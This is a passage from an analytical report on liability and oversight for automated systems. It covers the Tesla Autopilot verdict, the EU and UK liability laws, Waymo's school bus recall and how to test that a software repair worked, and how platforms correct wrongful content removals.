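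In August 2025, a Miami jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants, calls it the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. The jury put the harm at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to $243 million.

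#### The missing crash file

The plaintiffs spent years trying to get the data the car had recorded. Tesla said it didn't have the most important part. According to The Washington Post, an expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered evidence from the car's computer that the car had sent a file to Tesla within minutes of the crash and deleted its own copy. Tesla found the file on its servers and told the court that it had made an honest mistake in not producing the file earlier.

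The recovered data helped the plaintiffs argue that the car had detected the danger ahead and failed to respond properly. Without the data, the jury would have had to rely much more on McGee, who admitted he was looking for his phone. Police investigating an ordinary crash are unlikely to have an expert who can recover deleted files, so a denial like Tesla's would usually end the search.

#### Whether the car was defective

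The plaintiffs said that the car could have blocked Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked for hazards outside its lane, but that it lacked all three features.

Business groups supporting Tesla make the opposing case in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Florida courts may ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Under either test, they judge a product by what was technically known when the company made it. The groups argue that few cars had the three features in 2019, and that McGee overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator.

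Tesla may have been able to include a feature even if few cars had it. Since 2017, General Motors had sold Super Cruise, which watches the driver with a camera and works only on mapped motorways. The groups have a better argument about braking. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and may cause a crash behind it. Uber and Ford restricted their systems because of the same problem.

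It is harder to say whether the missing features would have prevented the crash. If Autopilot had refused to run, McGee would have been steering, and he might have reached for his phone anyway. The plaintiffs respond that Tesla had misled him about how safe Autopilot was, as Curley reported in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). In a 2016 advertisement, Tesla claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the company had staged the footage. Logs cannot show what McGee would have done in a different car, so the jury had to judge how much he had relied on the Tesla.

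The verdict also shows that a jury can assign part of the fault to the manufacturer even when the driver overrode the system with the accelerator. The NTSB's finding that the driver of the Tesla that hit a house in Katy did the same therefore wouldn't decide a lawsuit.

#### The appeal

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In November, Tesla was still arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

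Part of the argument is about the $200 million in punitive damages. The business groups call this almost five times the compensatory damages because they count only Tesla's $43 million share. It is about 1.6 times the full $129 million. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, so the award is over the limit if the limit is based on Tesla's share (about $128 million) but well under it if based on the full amount ($387 million).

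The groups also say that such awards discourage companies from adding safety features, since Tesla would have faced no claim about Autopilot if the car had no such features. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). Both effects are possible, and one verdict is little evidence of which is larger.

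### When a claimant can't see inside the system

US courts deal with hidden evidence mainly through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant material. If a company fails to do so, a judge can tell the jury to assume that the missing evidence would have hurt its case. According to Minsky's *Fla. Judge Backs Sanctions Against Tesla In Fatal Crash Suit* (2026), a Florida judge recommended such an instruction against Tesla in August 2026, in a separate lawsuit over a fatal crash.

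Claimants can sometimes prove their case without full access to an automated system. In 2022, an Australian court fined the hotel booking company Trivago A$44.7 million for misleading customers about its prices. Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* explains that the regulator's expert lacked full access to the algorithm but showed from the system's behaviour that it didn't favour the cheapest offers. The expert had plenty of behaviour to test because the system had ranked a huge number of offers. A pedestrian's claim usually concerns one crash, which gives an expert much less to test.

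#### The EU Product Liability Directive

Many European countries have no equivalent of American discovery, but the EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives claimants some of the same benefits. It replaces the 1985 directive, treats software as a product, and keeps the rule that claimants don't have to prove fault.

If a driverless taxi sold in 2027 hits a pedestrian in France, she first has to present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a video of the car hitting her on a clear road. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets, and to present it in a form people can understand. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the car was defective.

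The court also presumes a defect if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. Even if the company discloses its logs, the technology may be so complex that the pedestrian would still have excessive difficulty proving her case. She then only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

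Under the presumptions, the pedestrian can receive compensation even if nobody learns what went wrong. A company might even prefer losing a claim to disclosing a log that revealed a fault in every car it had sold, especially if the award were small.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. Older cars stay under the 1985 rules unless somebody substantially modifies them, and a software update can count as a substantial modification. Courts will need years to settle what counts as excessive difficulty.

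The new directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the loss of personal data. Like the 1985 directive, it won't help most people whose posts a platform wrongly removes. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have helped some claimants obtain evidence for other kinds of harm.

#### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

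Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can legally drive itself only after a company has taken responsibility for how it drives and obtained authorisation from the government. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity. The car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human.

While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how it drives. They still have to wear a seat belt, keep the car insured, and take over when the car issues a valid request to do so. If the car needs nobody in that seat, a licensed operator takes on the remaining duties. An injured person claims from the car's insurer under an earlier law from 2018, and the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

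The Act makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if this leads to a death or serious injury. It therefore directly addresses conduct like Cruise's. It also lets the government appoint inspectors who, much like the NTSB, investigate incidents without assigning blame.

Little of this has been tested. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations. The government planned to allow small driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

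### What outsiders can do about a platform's mistakes

In the United States, a user who sues a platform for wrongly removing a post seldom reaches discovery. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Courts have mostly applied this to decisions to remove posts as well as to leave them up. Another part of the section protects platforms that remove material in good faith. The First Amendment also protects many of a platform's choices about what to show, and a platform's terms of service usually let it remove almost anything.

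Under Section 230, a judge can dismiss a banned user's case before the platform has to disclose the bank entry or classifier score behind the removal. Benavides's family needed years of discovery to find the crash file, but a banned user would usually lose before discovery began. Some people who dislike how platforms moderate still defend Section 230, because without it a platform might remove far more to avoid being sued over what it left up.

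EU law relies more on supervision. Under the DSA, the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether a platform meets its legal duties, such as sending statements of reasons, and may test a sample of decisions. They don't investigate why the platform banned a particular person. Each platform chooses its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending it.

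Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data to study risks across a platform. They could in principle ask for a random sample of removed posts and measure how many were removed wrongly. This would avoid the problems with appeal figures, though a platform may object that the posts are private or the data is a trade secret.

The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta would be about $12 billion. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. The Commission objected to X's misleading blue check marks, its poor database of advertisements and its obstacles to researchers. The last two limited what outsiders could find out, though none of the three involved wrongful removal of content.

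In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram broke the DSA because their appeals didn't let users explain themselves or supply evidence. Meta disputed this. A final decision against Meta could improve appeals for all users in the EU, but it wouldn't establish why the company had banned any particular user.

### Whether moderation needs its own crash investigators

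No public body investigates individual wrongful removals the way the NTSB investigates crashes. The Oversight Board came closest in the Colombian cartoon case, but Meta chooses which of the Board's questions to answer. The EU's dispute bodies are more independent, but they only decide whether a post or account should be restored.

American police record about six million crashes a year, and the NTSB investigates very few, choosing those from which it may learn something new. An outside investigator of content moderation would also have to be selective, since platforms have reversed tens of millions of decisions after complaints from EU users. It could choose faults that affected thousands of people or cases that the platform couldn't explain.

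The difference in harm probably matters more. Governments created crash investigators because people were dying, whereas most wrongful removals are a nuisance. However, a false accusation of child exploitation can destroy someone's livelihood and reputation, and the harm from a removal during an election can't be undone after the vote. A new investigative body would also need legal power to obtain the platform's records, because it would have no wrecked car or witnesses to start from.

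Supporters of such a body could point to Discord's mistaken bans. Investigators with access to the company's records could check whether staff had reviewed the images, and publish their findings so that other platforms could learn from them. They could also find mistakes that users can't see, such as a bad entry in a database that several companies share. Staff might speak more openly to investigators if the findings couldn't be used to claim damages.

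The strongest objection concerns free speech. A government that could choose which removals to investigate could pressure platforms to keep its supporters' posts up. This danger is greater than in crash investigation, where the parties at least agree that the crash shouldn't have happened. Keeping the investigating body independent of ministers and limiting it to finding causes would help, but the choice of cases would remain political. Investigators would also have to read private messages and sometimes view illegal images.

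The legal scholar Evelyn Douek makes a different objection in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). She argues that regulators pay too much attention to individual posts and should examine how platforms design and run the whole system. Her objection applies to a body that would rule on posts one at a time, but less to one that used a single case to find a fault in the system, as the NTSB did when its investigation of a crash in Tempe found problems in Uber's safety culture.

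The United States has tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, investigated major hacking incidents and published a severely critical report on Microsoft in 2024. It had no power to subpoena records, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. A body that investigates content moderation would need more power and better protection from the sitting government.

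A cheaper first step would be to copy NHTSA's reporting order. A platform would have to tell its regulator within days of discovering that one fault had wrongly affected more than, say, 1,000 accounts, and report the cause once it knew it. Discord would have had to report its bug under this rule. The rule would share a weakness with NHTSA's order, because a platform that didn't look for faults would have nothing to report.

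## Repairing a fault and checking that the repair worked

Waymo looked for the fault that made its cars drive past stopped school buses, and its engineers found a cause within weeks. The company updated the whole fleet and reported the matter to NHTSA. A year later, NHTSA is asking whether the repair was adequate.

### From the faulty release to the recall

Most of these dates come from the recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA.

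| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend |
| Mid-September | Waymo installs the release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on while the stop arm is still out. Waymo's own monitoring picks this up |
| 25 September | The first of 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
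| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find that cars sometimes judge that they are blocking the bus |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix without waiting for the next normal release |
| 5 to 17 November | The update reaches the cars in stages |
| 14 November | The last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses |
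| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo updated the last car eight weeks after the first known event. A week later, on 24 November, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it. The recall changed nothing in the cars, which already had the update, but it put Waymo's diagnosis on the public record and gave the regulator a specific remedy to check.

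The diagnosis may not have covered every incident. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta "since May". In Austin, the school district's count starts in the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Any case that happened before the cars received the August release must have had another cause.

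Waymo also gave a different explanation at first. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. A car came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. Waymo said that the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*

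The first known event in the recall report has the same date, but the car in that event slowed to 5 mph, and neither document identifies the two as the same event. If they are the same, Waymo changed its explanation from what the car could detect to how it responded. Otherwise, two faults may have produced the same violation on one day. Waymo told ConsumerAffairs in October that it had already improved how its cars stop for school buses, so the November update wasn't its first attempt at a fix.

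### Violations after the update

Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November that software updates were in place. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that five more violations had happened since, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Those five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because 5 November was the first day of the rollout and some of the cars may still have had the old software. An investigator needs to know which version each car was running to determine whether the repair failed, and NHTSA requested this information from Waymo in a letter sent on 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

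Every Waymo car had the update by 12 January 2026, so old software didn't cause the violation that day, when a Waymo car drove past a bus after a remote agent wrongly answered "No" to the car's question. According to the NTSB, the car had been the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and four others passed the bus before the agent answered.

The January incident may be a sign that the November repair worked, although it looks like a failure of that repair. The fault in the August release made a car drive on because it classified itself as an obstruction. In January, the car stayed where it was until a person wrongly told it that there was no reason to wait. Correcting the car's priorities could not have prevented that mistake.

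A successful repair could make wrong answers from agents more common, because a car that waits instead of driving off on its own has time to ask an agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 10,000 encounters the old software drove off by itself six times and asked an agent 100 times, and that agents are wrong 2 per cent of the time. That gives eight violations, six caused by the software and two by wrong answers. The repair removes all six, but if the cars now wait longer and ask 200 times, wrong answers cause four violations, so the total falls only by half.

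To prevent wrong answers, Waymo could have the car ask separately whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. The original question combined the two, so a "No" could deny either one. If agents judge from a still picture, it may show flashing lights at a moment when they are dark, so a few seconds of video would help. Waymo could also keep the car stopped whenever its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agent answers, although the car might then wait indefinitely behind a parked bus whose stop arm is stuck out.

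#### NHTSA's query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted by Engadget. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it identified happened after the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times.

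By the published counts, about eight of 33 violations came after the update, well short of a majority. Austin had documented 19 by late November 2025 and 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News, though Blad gave 23 two weeks later. Atlanta's count rose from six to nine over about the same period. NHTSA must therefore know of many incidents that the two districts hadn't reported by January, because they happened later or in other cities, or because only Waymo's monitoring had recorded them.

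Outsiders can't check NHTSA's count of Waymo school bus incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post by a writer who read the filing, reports that NHTSA treats the total as confidential and lists only eight citations from Austin. News reports in November 2026 still gave Austin's count as 19, a figure that was a year out of date.

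Even if most of the incidents did happen after the update, that wouldn't prove the repair failed, because the two periods differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and almost a year passed between then and the query. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the 50 weeks that followed, 60 per cent would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have dropped from 2.2 to 0.6. To know how much of any such drop was due to the repair, NHTSA would need the number of school buses the cars met in each period. Its December 2025 letter asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

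### Testing a repair before release

Engineers should first reproduce the fault by replaying the sensor data from 22 September through the August release. If the software doesn't drive on as it did on the road, the simulation has left out something that mattered, and a good result from the repaired software wouldn't show that the repair worked.

To reproduce the January violation, Waymo would have to test people as well. It could show the same pictures and question to 20 other agents, under the same time pressure and without telling them why. If only one answers incorrectly, the first agent probably made an individual mistake. If eight do, retraining the first agent won't help, and Waymo should change the pictures or the question.

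The next step is to replay every known case, because a repair designed around one event may not cover the others. The Atlanta car came from a side street, whereas the Austin car in January was facing the bus across several lanes. Engineers should keep these cases permanently and rerun them on every new release, a practice called regression testing, because a change to one part of a program can break another part that used to work.

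Waymo's school bus fault was a regression of this kind, because a new prediction method interfered with a feature that had not caused this problem before. Tests on recorded school bus stops might have revealed the problem before the August release, provided they ran long enough for the cars to stop waiting for the bus.

The engineers also have to check for new faults that the repair could introduce. Waymo's cars now prioritize staying stopped over getting out of the way, so a good test would send a simulated ambulance up behind a car waiting for a school bus. Other tests would include a parked bus with its lights off and a bus on the far side of a divided road, where many states allow traffic to keep moving. A car that stopped in all of these cases would be driving badly, but it would pass every test based on past violations.

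#### Limiting the service in the meantime

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

In other cases, Waymo has accepted limits on where and when its cars drive. After cars drove into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps while engineers worked on the software, according to an NHTSA recall notice. After cars entered closed construction zones, it restricted freeway driving, according to another NHTSA notice. Waymo had no finished repair in either case, but it thought it had one in Austin.

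The demand was also broad, because it would have stopped the service for more than eight hours on every school day, including both rush hours. A narrower limit could have kept the cars off streets with school bus stops at those times. Whatever caused the new violations in January, Waymo's confidence in the November update had proved misplaced, so it then had less reason to refuse even this narrower limit.

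### How many clean encounters are enough

Faults on the road are so rare that a repair can seem to work simply because not enough time has passed. A simple calculation shows how long to wait. Suppose a car fails at a fraction p of the school buses it meets, and that each encounter is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n encounters without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, an engineer needs n to be large enough that this chance is no more than 5 per cent. For a small p, that happens when n × p is about 3, so the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean encounters is roughly

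p = 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Encounters without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In early December 2025, the Austin district lent Waymo its parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. School Transportation News quotes the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, saying that there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. That is unsurprising after such a limited test. Even if the cars had made 300 approaches without a failure, which is a generous guess, the test would have ruled out only failure rates above 1 in 100. The parking lot also had none of the traffic that confused the cars on the road.

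The fault was probably much rarer than that. Blad quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means 3,000, the cars had about 21,000 encounters in the seven weeks that produced the 12 citations, or one citation per 1,750 encounters. By the rule of three, Waymo would need 5,250 encounters without a citation to show that the rate had fallen at all, which would take less than two weeks. Showing that it had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level would take 52,500, or about half a school year.

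The rule applies only when there are no failures. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. One failure in 3,000 encounters is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 630.

#### What "no citations since March" can show

Waymo's statement covers about 32 weeks, from the end of March to early November, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and weeks without school buses provide no evidence of how a car behaves around them. At 3,000 encounters a week, the full 32 weeks would give 96,000 encounters and an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 32,000. If the holiday lasted 11 weeks, 63,000 encounters remain and the limit rises to 1 in 21,000.

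Holidays affect a short test far more than a long one. A company that installed a repair in June and announced in mid-August that there had been no violations would have barely tested it. Counting encounters instead of weeks avoids this problem.

Changes other than the repair can also affect the number of citations. When Austin's schools reopened in August 2026, the district stopped picking up high school students on neighbourhood streets and sent them to shared stops at places such as libraries and transit centres, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts*. Waymo's cars may now meet fewer stopped buses in Austin than they did a year earlier, or meet them in easier places, and that alone could reduce citations.

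A violation also leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police or the district acts on it. Austin has had cameras on all its buses since 2024, but other places may not. If only half of all violations lead to a citation, the limit of 1 in 21,000 becomes 1 in 10,500. Waymo could give a better figure from its own monitoring, which doesn't depend on citations.

The starting date is another weakness, because any record that begins the day after the last failure will contain no failures. March would be a fair place to start if Waymo had changed something then, such as how agents answer questions about buses. Otherwise the count should start on 17 November 2025, when the update was complete, and include every violation since.

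The calculation also assumes that encounters are independent and alike. But a car may meet the same bus on the same street every morning, and 3,000 such encounters provide less evidence than 3,000 different ones. If the cars struggle only with buses facing them across several lanes, and those make up 5 per cent of encounters, then 3,000 encounters without a failure include just 150 of the difficult kind. For those, the highest plausible failure rate is 1 in 50.

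Comparisons with human drivers don't show whether a repair worked. Waymo cites 10,000 human violations a year in Austin, which matches the level before the district installed its cameras. Hafezizadeh says the figure is now a little over 7,000 and credits a drop in repeat offenders. With either figure, a car could be better than the average driver both before and after a repair that did nothing.

### Repairing a platform's mistakes

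Most of this is easier for platforms, which can test a repair on millions of stored posts in an afternoon. But a platform usually has to stop the error and also undo the decisions it has already caused, and it can easily do one without the other. Discord, for example, said it had fixed its bug and restored every account, but some users disputed the second claim.

#### One wrong entry in a database

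In the Colombian police cartoon case of 2022, Meta's reviewers granted 210 appeals while the mistaken entry that had caused the removals stayed in the matching bank.

Meta deleted the entry only after the Oversight Board took up the case. The Board also wanted Meta to re-examine any entry if users often win appeals against the removals it causes, and to set a time limit for deleting wrong entries.

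A simple rule like that could suspend an entry as soon as eight of the first ten appeals against it succeed, and have someone compare the entry with the policy. A correct entry would almost never trigger the rule. The cartoon almost certainly would have, with some 200 appeals still to come. The rule wouldn't have prevented all of those wrongful removals, since a bank that scans old posts can remove many copies at once, before anyone has time to appeal.

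Deleting the entry may not stop the removals, because the bank may hold another copy of the same picture, cropped or compressed differently. Other companies may also hold a copy if the platform shares its hashes. Engineers can test the repair by uploading several versions of the picture and seeing whether they stay up. They can also add the picture to a bank of acceptable images, so that the removals don't start again if another reviewer makes the same mistake. They should also list and restore everything the entry ever removed, including the posts of people who never appealed.

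#### Moving a threshold

Raising a classifier's threshold is the quickest repair for wrongful removals, but it always lets more violations through. The first row below repeats the example from the beginning of the report, in which a million posts include 10,000 violations. The other rows give invented figures for two higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Violations removed | Violations missed | Acceptable posts removed | Share of removals that are right |
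|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.90 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 1,980 | 79.1% |
| 0.97 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 198 | 96.2% |

Moving from 0.70 to 0.90 spares 7,920 acceptable posts and misses another 1,500 violations, so the platform saves about five acceptable posts for each violation it lets through. Moving on to 0.97 spares only 1,782 more posts and misses another 2,500 violations. Whether either move is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is. If w is the harm of a wrongful removal and m the harm of a missed violation, the platform should remove posts with a given score only when the share of them that break the rule is above

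w / (w + m).

If a missed violation is twice as harmful as a wrongful removal, the platform should remove a post when the probability that it breaks the rule is above one third. Of the posts that score between 0.70 and 0.90, 16 per cent break the rule, so the platform should leave them up. Between 0.90 and 0.97 the share is 58 per cent, so it should remove those posts, which makes 0.90 the best of the three thresholds. A score can't be read as a probability, since a post that scores 0.80 here is probably acceptable.

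The formula gives different score thresholds for different actions. Covering a post with a warning does less harm than removing it, so the platform can use a lower threshold. A permanent ban does much more harm and needs a higher one. For suspected images of child abuse, a miss is so harmful that even fairly weak evidence can justify a temporary lock.

A platform has to choose w and m, because no formula can supply them. When people disagree about a threshold, they are often disagreeing about these two values without stating them.

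#### Retraining

Deleting a bank entry affects only the posts that match it, but retraining a classifier, for instance to stop it removing threats that journalists quote, changes the score of every post at least slightly. The old threshold may no longer suit the new model, so engineers have to set it again.

A model that makes fewer mistakes overall can also make new ones. Suppose that, out of the same million posts, the old model wrongly removed 9,900 and the new one wrongly removes 8,000. If only 3,000 posts are in both groups, the new model has corrected 6,900 mistakes and made 5,000 new ones. Those 5,000 posts may have something in common, such as a dialect, so engineers should read a sample of them before they release the model.

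Developers who retrain a moderation model to stop it removing quoted threats should keep some of the original complaints out of the training data, so that they can test the model on posts it has never seen. A model that has trained on a journalist's post will probably get that post right, whether or not it has learned to distinguish quoting a threat from making one.

The platform can then run the new model alongside the old one for a week or two, without letting it remove anything, and compare their decisions. After the release, reviewers can check a random sample of what it removes. By the rule of three, if they find no mistakes among 300 removals, the share that is wrong is probably below 1 per cent, although a platform that removes 10 million posts a month could still be wrongly removing almost 100,000 of them.
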